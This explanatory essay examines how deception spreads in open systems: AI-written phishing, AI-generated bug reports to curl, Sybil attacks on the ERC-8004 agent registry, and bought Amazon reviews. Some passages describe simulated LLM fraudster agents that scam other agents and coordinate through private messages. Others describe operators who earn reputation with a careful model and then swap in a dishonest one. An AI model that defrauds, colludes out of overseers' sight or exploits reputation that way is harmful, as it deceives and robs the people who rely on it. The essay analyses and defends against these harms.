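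However, the Virus Bulletin test makes it unlikely that AI-written spam in general gets through so easily. If half of the spam in that test came from language models, as in Barracuda's sample a year earlier, a filter that missed 0.1% of all spam missed at most 0.2% of the AI-written half. Real campaigns go to thousands of people, some of whom report them, and commonly lead to websites that filters already recognize. With the researchers' 63 test emails, a filter had little to judge except the wording. The experiment is therefore probably most relevant to small, carefully aimed frauds, which also cost their victims the most.

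Detectors can still catch much phishing from its wording alone. The Teesside researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written phishing by its style, and it was right 96% of the time on their small sample. Heiding (2026) tested language models as detectors, and the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, caught 97.25% of phishing emails in the larger of two tests without a false alarm. That model dates from 2024, and current ones may well do better. Used alone, a detector with a 97.25% catch rate would allow a supply share of about 80% for an exposure of 10%, well short of the 99% that the better commercial filters allow. It would be more useful as a second check on what those filters miss. If the two made mistakes independently, only about 3% of the missed phishing would get past the second check. Their mistakes are probably correlated, though, because a message that fools one filter is more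 likely than average to fool another.

### Calls from unknown numbers

Telephone users have had much less help. In 2020 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked adults in the United States what they do when their mobile phone receives a call from an unknown number. Only 19% said they generally answer, while 67% said they don't answer but would check a voicemail, and 14% said they ignore the voicemail too.

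A spam filter can read a whole email before the recipient sees it, but a call filter has to act before the caller has said anything, so it has little to judge except the number and its history. People have compensated by refusing all calls from unknown numbers. This crude filter catches every fraudulent stranger, but its false-alarm rate among honest strangers is 100%. People who follow this rule may still happily use the telephone to talk to friends, but it has collapsed as a way for anyone new to reach them.

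Voicemail probably makes people quicker to give up answering calls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a junk call causes 1 unit of annoyance and that answering a genuine call is worth 10 units more than missing it. The break-even share *d*\* is then about 91%, as it was for the reader of free advice, so people should keep answering even when most calls are junk. But if a genuine caller can leave a message, answering at once may be worth only 1 unit more than calling back later, and *d*\* falls to 50%. A substitute therefore lowers the share of deception that people will tolerate. It also gives honest callers a reason to send a text instead, which would leave a larger proportion of junk among the remaining calls.

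### What a person can check

Some items are too important to throw away on a program's guess, and then a person has to look. Let *v* be the value of a true item and *k* the cost of checking one item, true or false. If a share *d* is fake, a check yields (1 − *d*)*v* on average and costs *k*, so checking pays while

*d* < 1 − *k*/*v*.

This is the break-even share again, where the loss from a fake is the wasted check, *k*, and the gain from a true item is *v* − *k*. If a newspaper's staff need two hours to check a tip from the public, and a true tip saves them 20 hours of reporting, checking is worthwhile until 90% of the tips are fake.

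Staff time also limits checking. If the staff can spare 20 hours a week, they can check ten tips. If eleven arrive every week, the backlog grows by one a week indefinitely, even if every tip is true and worth ten times the effort. Long delays begin before arrivals reach capacity, because tips arrive unevenly. In the simplest queue model, with random arrivals and checks of varying length, the average time from a tip's arrival to the end of its check is 1/(capacity − arrivals). That is a fifth of a week at five tips a week, one week at nine, and two weeks at nine and a half. A small increase can therefore swamp a desk that has coped for years, and the change will feel sudden to the people working there.

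The queue also limits the share of fakes, but that limit depends on how many true items arrive. If two true tips come in each week, the newspaper can handle eight fakes, a share of 80%. If eight true tips come in, it has room for only two fakes, or 20%. In both cases, the queue fails before checking stops being worthwhile.

A filter in front of the desk would leave the staff less to read, but it would also discard some true tips. If five of 100 tips are true, and the filter catches 90% of the fakes but also discards 10% of the true ones, the staff would have about 14 tips to read instead of 100. A gossip column might accept losing a tenth of its true tips, but somebody responsible for security holes in widely used software might not.

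### Bug reports to curl

The curl project is in that position. Its program, curl, transfers data over the internet and is built into phones, cars, televisions and much else. It has perhaps thirty billion installations, according to *The pressure*, a post on project founder Daniel Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se. Anyone can report a suspected vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and from April 2019 the project paid a bounty for each one that proved real. By the time the scheme ended, it had paid over $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities.

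| Period | Volume of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | less than half the 2025 rate | somewhat over 15% |
| 2025 | about two a week in the first half | about 5% or less |
| April 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

In 2025 language models made it easy to produce long, plausible reports about flaws that did not exist. *Death by a thousand slops* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025) describes the effect on curl's seven-member security team. Each report occupied three or four members for between half an hour and three hours each. If three people spend an hour each, a report takes three hours of work. Two reports a week would then take six hours, but eight arrived in one week that July, which would take 24. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, worked on it full time, but some of his colleagues might have had only three hours a week for the whole project. If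 all six of the other members had three hours each, they could supply 18 hours a week between them.

The drop in the confirmed share made this worse. As the share of reports that were not vulnerabilities rose from about 85% to about 95%, the number the team had to read to find a real vulnerability rose from six or seven to 20, and the checking time for each one rose from about 20 hours to about 60. By the formula, checking was still worthwhile if finding a vulnerability was worth more than 60 hours of work, which it surely was for a program on billions of devices. But the benefit went to everybody who used curl, while only seven people did the checking. They ran out of time and patience at a share of invalid reports that society as a whole should have been willing to tolerate.

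Most of the useless reports were not deceptive in the sense used here. Stenberg thought about 20% of submissions in the first half of 2025 were "AI slop", his term for worthless machine-written reports, and many of their senders seemed to believe they were helping. The other useless reports were mistaken in more ordinary ways, or he could not tell. An honest mistake takes the team as long to check as a lie, so a limit on human checking capacity has to count every false item. Honest errors may use up most of that capacity before the first deceiver arrives.

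The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 and told people to send reports through the code-hosting site GitHub instead of HackerOne, the platform that had run the scheme. Stenberg wanted to remove the incentive to make things up. He rejected charging a fee for each report, partly because it would deter some people with real findings. He wrote on daniel.haxx.se that the number of reports dropped substantially within weeks, though he could not tell whether this was because the bounties had ended or because the project had moved to GitHub. GitHub's tools proved unsuitable, and on 1 March the project returned to HackerOne, still without a bounty.

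Then the reports became good. daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) records that by April the slop had stopped being a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. Better AI models are a more likely cause than the end of the bounty, because maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. The bounty also cannot fully explain why curl had suffered so much in 2025, since HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise in reports at other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails.

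Later reports have mostly described real problems, if not always vulnerabilities. daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reviews 45 supposed vulnerabilities that an Anthropic scanning service sent to the curl project in November 2026. The team confirmed five (11%) and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Only four described no real problem, and one of those recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The share of fake reports was therefore 89% if that means everything that was not a vulnerability, or 9% if it means only problems that did not exist. Either way, the team had a lot of work to do, and eleven of the bugs were still waiting when Stenberg wrote.

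Accurate reports turned out to be harder to handle than slop. The team can close a false report once someone has shown that it is false, but for a real vulnerability they must also write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an advisory. By late May 2026 the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg observed on daniel.haxx.se that the backlog would grow unless the team dealt with reports about as fast as they came in. The team was close to falling behind, even though hardly any of the reports were deceptive.

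In July the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, so the system survived by temporarily ceasing to be open. They came back rested, and Stenberg knew of no harm to users, although he said it was too early to be sure. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws in curl for years, which in rare circumstances could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. If the researcher had tried to report it in July, the maintainers' notice would have asked them to return in August.

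Since 26 October the project has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg acknowledges on daniel.haxx.se that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, and that each report still takes as much work as before. He hopes more people will share that work.

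## What happens when new identities cost almost nothing

It makes little difference to curl's maintainers whether eight bad reports come from one person or from eight. But someone reading eight good reviews takes them to be the opinions of eight people, so it matters a great deal if one person wrote them all.

Suppose a system has 1,000 honest users with one account each, and one party opens 4,000 more. That party now runs 80% of the accounts, although it is only one of 1,001 participants. We therefore learn little about safety from a rule such as "the system survives until half of its accounts are deceptive" unless we also know what an account costs.

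### One party, many accounts

The obvious defence is an authority that checks who people are. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur asked whether a large computer network could work without one. A participant who knows nothing about two accounts can confirm that they belong to different parties only by setting a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a short time limit. But the weakest honest participant must be able to solve one puzzle in that time, so a party with *m* times as much computing power can solve *m* puzzles and claim *m* accounts.

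Everybody also has to take the test at the same time, since otherwise one machine can take it repeatedly and claim an account each time it passes. Having members vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, a group that controls five accounts can vouch for as many fake accounts as it likes.

Douceur concludes that a system without a central authority can rule out Sybil identities only under three conditions. All participants must have nearly the same resources, they must test every account simultaneously, and more participants must vouch for each account than there are dishonest participants in the whole system. He considers these conditions unrealistic on a large scale, and the spread of rented computing power since 2002 has hardly made the first one easier to meet.

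Extra accounts reduce the share of dishonest participants that a system can tolerate. Suppose it works as long as no more than a share *φ* of accounts is deceptive, and each deceiver runs *m* accounts while honest users run one. The tolerable share of deceivers among participants is then

*φ* / [*φ* + *m*(1 − *φ*)].

A system that can tolerate a third of its accounts being deceptive can tolerate a third of its participants being deceptive if everyone has one account. If each deceiver has ten accounts and everyone else still has one, the limit falls to about 5% of participants, and with 1,000 accounts per deceiver it falls to about 0.05%. Douceur uses a simpler and stricter limit, *φ*/*m*, where *φ* is the share of deceptive accounts the system can tolerate and *m* is the number of accounts each deceiver has.

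### Why honest newcomers pay

A cheat can also use accounts one after another, as the deceiver in the simulated car market did when a seller's reputation fell too low. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When the group found her out, she joined other groups with new stories.

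Friedman and Resnick studied the problem with a game. In each round, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheaters get nothing. If only one player cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim loses 1. A fraction *α* of the players leaves after each round, newcomers replace them, and everyone can look up what any name has done.

If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated without good reason in the previous round by cheating them. A cheater then gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so almost everyone cooperates. If new names are free, the cheater returns as a newcomer and loses nothing. The players could threaten to stop cooperating as soon as anybody cheats, but then one malicious player or one accidental mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

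A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes cheat them. This makes a new identity worth less than an old one. If a fraction *α* of the players leave each round, the average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*), or about 0.95 when a tenth leave. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does substantially better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers have to accept this treatment because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats.

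The loss in this game is small, about half the value of one honest exchange per player over a lifetime. But the dues only have to cancel the gain from one deception, which everyone learns about at once. They would have to be much higher if a cheat could deceive ten people before anyone noticed. In real markets, dues take various forms. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and when people trade cards for the game Magic online, the person without a reputation sends his card first and hopes that the other one arrives.

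### When a fresh start pays

Let *g* be a cheat's gain from each deception, *n* the number of deceptions before the account is useless, and *c* the cost of a new account that people will trust. Each account brings in *ng* and costs *c*, so cheating pays as long as

*ng* > *c*.

If each deception has a chance *q* of exposing the account, *n* is 1/*q* on average.

In an invented example, a fake seller makes $20 from each victim, and each sale has a 20% chance of exposing him. On average, he deceives five people and takes $100 before he needs a new account. If a new account costs $1, he makes an average of $99 per account. Faster detection alone will not stop him, because the $20 from one victim covers 20 new accounts. To make the fraud unprofitable, the operator has to raise the price of an account above $100, or catch him after an average of two victims and raise it above $40. An honest seller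 who makes $2 a sale would need 50 sales to earn back a $100 fee.

The cost of an account also affects how many deceptive accounts there are. Suppose that swindlers can take a total of $10,000 a month from a marketplace with 1,000 honest sellers, and that each fake account lasts a month. If an account costs $100, up to 100 fakes can break even on average, which makes the supply share 9%. At $1, up to 10,000 can break even, and the share is 91%. Buyers would probably leave long before the share got that high, so swindlers would not get the full $10,000. A single swindler would also have no reason to open accounts that compete with each other. Still, AI agents can push a market past its limit by making accounts cheaper to create and run, even if no one becomes less honest.

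### A public registry for AI agents

ERC-8004, the standard for public feedback on AI agents, went live in January 2026 on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). It launched a few days later on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, and soon attracted many accounts. An owner enters an agent in an identity registry, which gives it a number and can link to a description of what it does. Other people and agents can then score it in a reputation registry. A third registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, was not yet operating when researchers collected their data.

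Owners and operators may not rate their own agents. But the registry identifies them only by their wallet addresses, which anyone can create for free, so an owner can praise his own agent from another wallet. An earlier draft required agents to authorise each reviewer, which would have kept out hostile strangers but not the agent's own fake reviewers. Ethereum acknowledged in that draft that Sybil attacks were still possible, and expected others to build services that assess the reviewers.

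Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all 173,473 agents and roughly 155,000 ratings recorded on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. A new wallet is empty, so it can't pay the fee for posting a rating until somebody sends it money. To find reviewers who might be the same party, the researchers traced each reviewer's first money to its source and flagged reviewers who shared one. They then removed the flagged reviewers' ratings to see what remained.

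| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with at least one flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Reviewers who share a source of money may still be different parties. Customers of one exchange might receive their first funds from the same wallet, and a company might pay the fees of its real users. A careful cheat, meanwhile, could fund each wallet separately and escape notice. The percentages are therefore estimates with errors in both directions. Some of the behaviour is still hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a single contract. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets never did anything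 again. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had made at least one payment of the type these agents normally accept, so most had probably never bought anything from the agents they rated.

Ethereum had a larger share of flagged reviewers than BNB Smart Chain but lost a much smaller share of its feedback, partly because some reviewers write far more than others. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 of the 29,444 ratings, almost three-quarters.

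Those 20 wallets account for the volume of flagged ratings, but not for the number of agents left without valid ones, because they rated only 312 of the 4,310 rated agents. The other 25 or so flagged reviewers must have rated at least 3,198 more. Most of the agents they rated had no ratings from anyone else, so removing the flagged ratings left those agents with none. The share of reviewers who are false is therefore a poor measure of the damage, because it doesn't show how many ratings they write, how many agents they rate, or whether honest reviewers have rated the same agents.

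Even on Ethereum, the overall figures understate the problem for someone who wants to hire an agent. Among rated agents that had a valid description and offered a service, 81% had at least one flagged rating, compared with 26% of all rated agents. For those that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by about 16 points. Customers would look mainly at agents that offer a service, so the exposure share here is probably well above the supply share.

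Only 3% of registered agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid description and a declared service. In a separate analysis of Ethereum up to June 2026, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David classed about 95% of agents as inactive. In such a registry, a party with 5% of the accounts could in principle run every active one. However, owning thousands of accounts does not prove bad intent. Xiong and colleagues found that an account on Base associated with the platform Nookplot had registered 6,975 agents and transferred nearly all of them to different addresses.

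Posting a rating cost about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.27 cents on Base. On Base, the median agent that had received payments had taken in 70 cents, about 259 times the cost of a rating. This comparison shows how little money a cheat needs to post a rating, but not how much a fake rating earns, because a payment is not the same as a profit from fraud, and the study did not establish whether anybody lost money. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry require proof of a real transaction and limit the influence of all wallets with the same funder. Asking reviewers to declare a payment would not help, since on Base 92.6% of the ratings with a declared payment came from flagged reviewers, the same proportion as among ratings without one.

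On BNB Smart Chain and Base, the ratings were evidently close to useless for telling good agents from bad. But they had been in use for little more than three months and may never have worked, so we cannot infer from the study what share of false reviewers would ruin a registry whose ratings did work.

### Fraudsters who work together

One party's accounts can also coordinate perfectly, while separate swindlers may not know of each other. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much coordination matters on a simulated social network with 100 ordinary agents and ten fraudulent ones. The fraudsters posted scams such as fake investments, drew victims into private conversations and asked them for money. In one version, they could also message each other privately.

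The ten fraudsters deceived 41% of the ordinary agents with the private channel and 17% without it. The channel also raised the share of conversations that ended in a successful fraud from 35% to 60%. Deceptive accounts made up about 9% of the total in both versions, so coordination alone made them roughly 2.4 times as harmful. The true effect of coordination may be larger, because even without private messages the fraudsters could apparently recognise and support each other's posts.

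Both versions used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, to run the fraudsters. The fraudsters posed as ordinary users and commented on one another's posts, which made the scams look popular and led the network to show the posts more often. They also shared information about their targets, and 41% of the victims they approached had dealt with at least two of them. A victim who asked for a second opinion could therefore get it from an accomplice.

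Ren and colleagues also varied the number of ordinary agents, this time with DeepSeek-V3, a less effective fraudster. Ten fraudsters deceived 12 of 100 agents (12%), 15 of 200 (7.5%) and 7 of 500 (1.4%). Between 100 and 500 agents, the rate fell by more than the added population can explain, perhaps because the fraudsters' posts became harder to find or because honest posts crowded them out. But three population sizes are too few to locate a tipping point, and the results are noisy. Apparently the same setup of ten fraudsters and 100 ordinary agents produced rates from 11% to 15% in different parts of the study.

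The victims' ability mattered even more than collusion. When Ren and colleagues switched the ordinary agents from Qwen-2.5-32B to the stronger DeepSeek-V3, the share deceived fell from 11% to 1%. All these models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

Banning worked well too. A monitoring agent that removed suspicious accounts cut the share of victims from 15% to 3%. It found about three-quarters of the fraudsters and removed no honest accounts. But bans would be less effective if each fraudster could return within minutes under a new name. The monitor would have to catch the same party again and again, and the victims would have no history to warn them.

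### What an agent's reputation attaches to

The argument so far assumes that a reputation works if the agent keeps its name. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) dispute this in *Dissociative Identity*. An AI agent consists of a language model, written instructions (its prompt), stored memories and tools, and its operator can replace any of them without changing the name. A good record may then describe an agent that no longer exists. A developer in a forum thread about *ERC-8004* raised the same concern, pointing out that an agent's registered identity doesn't include the model it runs on.

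An operator could exploit this by using a careful model to earn a good reputation through thousands of tiny deals, then switching to a dishonest one for a large deal. Hu and colleagues add that the agent learns nothing lasting from a bad rating. The model's parameters do not change during use, and the operator can erase the agent's memory of the punishment.

Their argument is strongest where we use reputation to predict behaviour. Even an honest operator may install a new model that makes mistakes the old one never made, and nobody could predict them from the record. The argument is weaker where reputation deters bad behaviour. A restaurant can replace its chef overnight, yet diners still trust its name because the owner would lose money if the food became bad. Similarly, the condition *ng* > *c* doesn't depend on whether the agent minds losing its account, because somebody has to pay *c*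 and that person can be deterred.

Hu and colleagues accept that punishing the operator works today, when most agents have an identifiable one. They expect it to fail as agents hire other agents and the responsible person becomes harder to find, or when an agent earns enough to pay for its own computing and has no owner. So the disagreement is largely about whether agents will continue to have someone behind them with something to lose. Several proposals are meant to ensure that they do.

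### Owners, deposits and proof of personhood

One approach is to make every agent traceable to an owner. Hu and colleagues discuss the "algorithmic corporation", a proposed legal entity that AI systems would run, people would own and others could sue. They also favour tying an agent's identity cryptographically to its exact configuration, so that any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation. This would stop an operator from building a reputation with a careful model and then switching to a dishonest one. But an agent's memory changes every time it learns something, so if memory counted as part of the configuration, the agent could never build a reputation. If the rule exempted memory, an operator could change the agent's behaviour through its memories instead.

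Hu and colleagues would also monitor agents continuously, which they consider acceptable because agents have no relevant privacy interests. But the agents' owners do have such interests. Monitoring an agent that books medical appointments or negotiates a salary reveals a great deal about its owner, and even a record of when it acts and with whom may be sensitive.

A deposit can deter a cheat without revealing who he is, as long as he loses it when caught and it exceeds what he could take before then, which is $100 in the fake seller example. Honest participants get it back when they leave, so it costs them less than a fee of the same size. But someone has to decide who forfeits a deposit, and Friedman and Resnick doubted that internet users would trust a central authority to do so. In the *ERC-8004* thread, the makers of a service called AgentChain describe a way to do without one for computing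 jobs. An agent locks up money before it delivers a result, anyone can challenge the result, and an automatic check of the disputed step decides who loses the money. This doesn't work for disputes that software can't check, such as whether an old LP arrived scratched.

Like large deposits, entry fees shut out honest people who cannot afford them. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which a dollar matters a hundred times as much to poor participants as to rich ones. In that population, a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat also keeps out honest participants who are poor.

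Proof of personhood instead limits the number of accounts each person can have. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", where everyone who attends in person receives one online persona and can remain anonymous. Friedman and Resnick had earlier described a way to do this through an intermediary, using envelopes as an illustration. An applicant writes a pseudonym on a slip of paper, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies this signature onto the slip. She now has a certified pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen. In practice, encryption replaces the envelope. She should wait before using the pseudonym, because an intermediary who saw it appear right after her application could guess that it was hers.

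The intermediary still has to make sure that nobody applies twice. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that this takes a manual or in-person process in practice, which may be slow and expensive in a large system. People can also lend or sell their credentials. At $50 each, credentials for 4,000 accounts would cost $200,000, which is a serious obstacle to someone faking reviews of a café but perhaps not to a government. The fake seller who makes $100 from each account would still profit after paying $50. The method also suits AI agents poorly, because one person may have good reasons to run twenty of them, and a single certified agent can approach thousands of victims.

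Privacy also depends on how widely each pseudonym applies. If each person had a single pseudonym for the whole internet, a bad reputation would follow a cheat everywhere, but a person's comments in an Alcoholics Anonymous group would also be linked to everything else she does there. Friedman and Resnick mention a seller of sex toys who might not want to sell children's toys under the same name. Rules that let her use a separate name for each trade would also let a cheat in one trade enter another without the bad reputation.

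## How fake reviews distort ratings and weaken trust

A dishonest seller can rate their own goods from many accounts, using their own or paying to use other people's. How much they gain depends on how many honest ratings they have to outweigh and how the site combines ratings.

### How far false ratings move a score

Suppose a product has 100 honest reviews averaging 3.5 stars. Fifty false five-star reviews lift the average to 4.0, and 200 lift it to 4.5. If the honest average is *h* and a share *φ* of all the reviews are false fives, the site displays

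(1 − *φ*)*h* + 5*φ*.

To reach a target *t*, the cheat therefore needs false reviews to make up a share *φ* = (*t* − *h*)/(5 − *h*) of the total. If the honest average *h* is 3.5, that share is a third for a target of 4.0 and two-thirds for 4.5. The average rises smoothly, and each false review adds a little less than the one before. A new product with ten honest reviews needs only five false ones to go from 3.5 to 4.0, while a product with 10,000 needs 5,000.

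A site could instead display the median, the middle rating when all of them are put in order. An attacker can set the median to any value he likes only if he controls half of all ratings, but he may need fewer to move it in the direction he wants. Suppose the 100 honest reviews are 30 fives, 25 fours, 20 threes, 15 twos and 10 ones. Their mean is 3.5 and their median is 4. Lowering the median to 1 would take 81 false reviews, or 45% of the new total. Raising it to 5 would take only 41, or 29%, because 30 honest customers have already given five stars. The first 39 false five-star reviews would leave the median at 4, but two more would raise it to 5, so small attacks have no effect until they reach a size where the median changes abruptly. The median is also a crude measure, since every product that most customers rate five would have the same score.

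Far fewer false entries can reverse a close contest. A product with 100 honest reviews averaging 4.4 needs 21 false fives to overtake a rival at 4.5. If 505 people in an election poll of 1,000 prefer one candidate and 495 the other, 11 false answers reverse the result. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that answers online surveys in the character of an invented person and passes almost all the standard checks for inattentive or automated respondents. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false answers would have reversed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. National polls usually have a thousand or more respondents, so that is at most a few percent of the answers.

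Westwood's calculation gives the number of false answers an attacker would need, not the number found in actual surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that he overstates the danger and conflates separate risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found little sign of chatbots in survey data so far, though two of its authors work for Prolific, a company that recruits survey respondents.

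### Buying five stars

Sellers on Amazon have long bought reviews in private Facebook groups. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, collected data from these groups by hand and then tracked the products on Amazon. According to Gandhi and Hollenbeck (2023), in *The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews*, the research team watched 23 groups in an average week, each with about 16,000 members and 568 posts from sellers per day.

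A reviewer who answers a post buys the product on Amazon, gives it five stars, often without opening the box, and shows the seller the review. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal and sometimes adds $5 to $10. Amazon sees a real purchase by a real customer, so asking for proof of a transaction, as Xiong and colleagues recommend for the registry of AI agents, would make each fake review more expensive but would not stop this kind of fraud.

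But the expense is modest. Under Gandhi and Hollenbeck's assumptions, if a $25 product costs $15 to make, a fake review costs the seller about $19, including sales tax, the PayPal fee and Amazon's commission. A genuine sale earns the seller $8, so three extra sales pay for the review. If the product costs $20 to make, the review costs about $24 and a sale earns only $3, so the seller needs nine extra sales. Sellers with lower production costs therefore have more reason to buy reviews.

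Ratings and sales rose as soon as sellers began buying reviews and fell soon after they stopped. Sherry He and colleagues take the fall in ratings as a sign that mostly sellers of low-quality products buy reviews, since genuine customers were evidently disappointed. In a summary published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, they report that Amazon deleted about 40% of the fake reviews, but took more than 100 days on average. By then, sellers had usually already made their extra sales.

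### What shoppers choose

In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2022) tested how fake reviews affect people's choices. They asked 10,000 people in the United Kingdom to shop for headphones, a dashboard camera or a cordless vacuum cleaner on an imitation of Amazon. Each participant chose one of five equally priced products and had a chance of receiving it free. Which?, the consumer organisation that funded the study, had rated one product a "Best Buy", one a "Don't Buy" and the other three mediocre, but participants did not see these ratings.

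A control group saw only informative reviews. The other groups saw inflated star ratings for the Don't Buy product, the worst of five, and most of these groups also saw false written reviews. The inflated stars alone made people 5.8 percentage points more likely to choose that product. This was a 55% increase, which implies that about 10.5% of the control group had chosen it. The false written reviews added about 6 points more, so roughly 22% of participants who saw both chose the worst product, slightly more than the 20% expected from random choice. The reviews no longer helped people avoid the worst product, though they may still have helped some find the best one.

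Clumsy fake reviews, in which the reviewer admitted to being paid or described the wrong product, worked about as well as other fakes. Fake reviews affected people who shopped online often more than people who seldom did.

To express the harm in money, Akesson and colleagues gave another 1,000 people accurate information about the products and measured what they would pay for each. Inflated stars and false text together cost shoppers about 12 cents for every dollar spent. The loss was 13 cents for people who trusted reviews and 8 cents for people who did not, so distrust gave only partial protection. A warning at the top of the search page, with tips on spotting fakes, reduced the harm by 44%. It moved people from the worst product to the mediocre ones but did not increase the share who chose the best.

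These losses come from a shop where one product in five, always the worst one, has fake reviews. Prices were also fixed, whereas real sellers can change theirs when a competitor cheats or shoppers stop believing ratings.

### Misinformation and mistrust

Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, account for these reactions. They distinguish the harm a fake review does by misleading people about a product from the harm that people's awareness of fakes does to the whole rating system. Mistrust can hurt a seller who has never bought a review, even in a product category where no seller has.

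Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (December 2024 draft) studied about 1,500 products that had bought reviews in Facebook groups, along with close competitors. To estimate which reviews were fake, they looked for people who gave five stars to several products known to buy reviews. Sellers in these groups draw on a limited pool of reviewers, so such people are probably being paid. They estimated that 47% of the five-star reviews on an average cheating product were fake, and that these fake reviews raised its rating by about 0.7 stars.

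As a result, the cheating products had an average rating of 4.34, practically the same as their close competitors' 4.31. Yet the researchers estimated that only 41% of genuine reviewers would give an average cheating product five stars, compared with 64% for an honest one. If a share *θ* of a product's reviews are false fives and a share *q* of genuine reviewers give it five stars, the share of five-star reviews on its page is

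*θ* + (1 − *θ*)*q*.

When *q* is 41%, the worse product's share of five-star reviews reaches the honest product's 64% at a *θ* of 39%. Above that, a shopper who compares the two products by their share of five-star reviews will choose the worse one.

The shoppers surveyed suspected that many products had bought reviews, but they could not tell which ones. In July 2023 the researchers surveyed 401 people, who guessed on average that 31% of Amazon products had bought reviews. The figure in the study's own data was 19%, although that sample was built around known cheats and does not represent Amazon as a whole. The respondents then looked at individual product pages and estimated the chance that each product had bought reviews. Their estimates averaged 42% for products that had and 39% for products that had not. In a later survey of 100 people, those who read the reviews did no better, with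 averages of 35.2% and 34.8%.

The survey's payments could have distorted these answers. A respondent who answered *x*% earned *x* cents if the product had bought reviews and 100 − *x* cents if it had not, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have earned the most on average by answering 0%. Median answers of 36% to 40% suggest that few people reasoned this way. The answers are still rough, since respondents gave an average estimate of 11% even for an Amazon gift card.

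The researchers used these beliefs to model how shoppers read a rating. Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 40% chance that a seller has bought reviews, and that 38% of a cheating seller's reviews are fake. If 80% of a product's reviews are positive and the seller has cheated, only about 68% of the genuine reviews are positive. Allowing for both possibilities, she estimates that about 75% of genuine reviews are positive. For a product with 60% positive reviews, her estimate is about 50%. Mistrust therefore lowers her opinion of every product, especially mediocre ones. This example ignores her other knowledge of product quality, which the full model includes.

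The researchers then used weekly sales to estimate how demand responds to price and expected quality, and simulated the market with and without fake reviews. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, which summarises the 2025 version, reports that sellers who bought reviews raised prices and still sold 27.2% more units, while honest sellers cut prices and sold 4.4% less. The 2024 draft put these figures at 25.4% and 4.1%, and its simulations also separate the two harms. The changes below are measured after sellers have adjusted their prices, relative to a market with no fake reviews and full trust.

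| Simulated market | Shoppers' total gain | Honest sellers' unit sales | Platform revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews, full trust | −0.8% | −2.6% | +0.7% |
| No fake reviews, mistrust | +0.15% | −1.5% | −1.7% |
| Fake reviews and mistrust | −0.7% | −4.1% | −1.0% |

Mistrust alone leaves shoppers slightly better off. They make more mistakes, but most of these are small, and sellers who can no longer stand out by their ratings have to compete on price. The 2025 version likewise attributes most of the loss to misinformation and finds that price competition largely offsets the harm mistrust does to consumers. Honest sellers lose sales to mistrust and also have to charge less.

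The draft's figures imply that shoppers lost about 0.6 cents per dollar spent, roughly a twentieth of the loss Akesson and colleagues found. The difference is at least partly due to the settings. In the experiment, the fake reviews always promoted the worst product, while on Amazon many people would have bought the product with fake reviews anyway or switched to one only slightly worse. Honest sellers on Amazon could also win back some customers by lowering prices.

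### What a platform earns from fakes

Amazon takes a share of each sale, so it can gain from reviews that persuade people to buy. In the 2024 draft, Gandhi and colleagues wrote that removing both the fake reviews and the mistrust would slightly reduce Amazon's revenue, but in their simulations revenue rose, as the table shows. In the 2025 version, they conclude that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, though they also identify limits to its incentive to police them.

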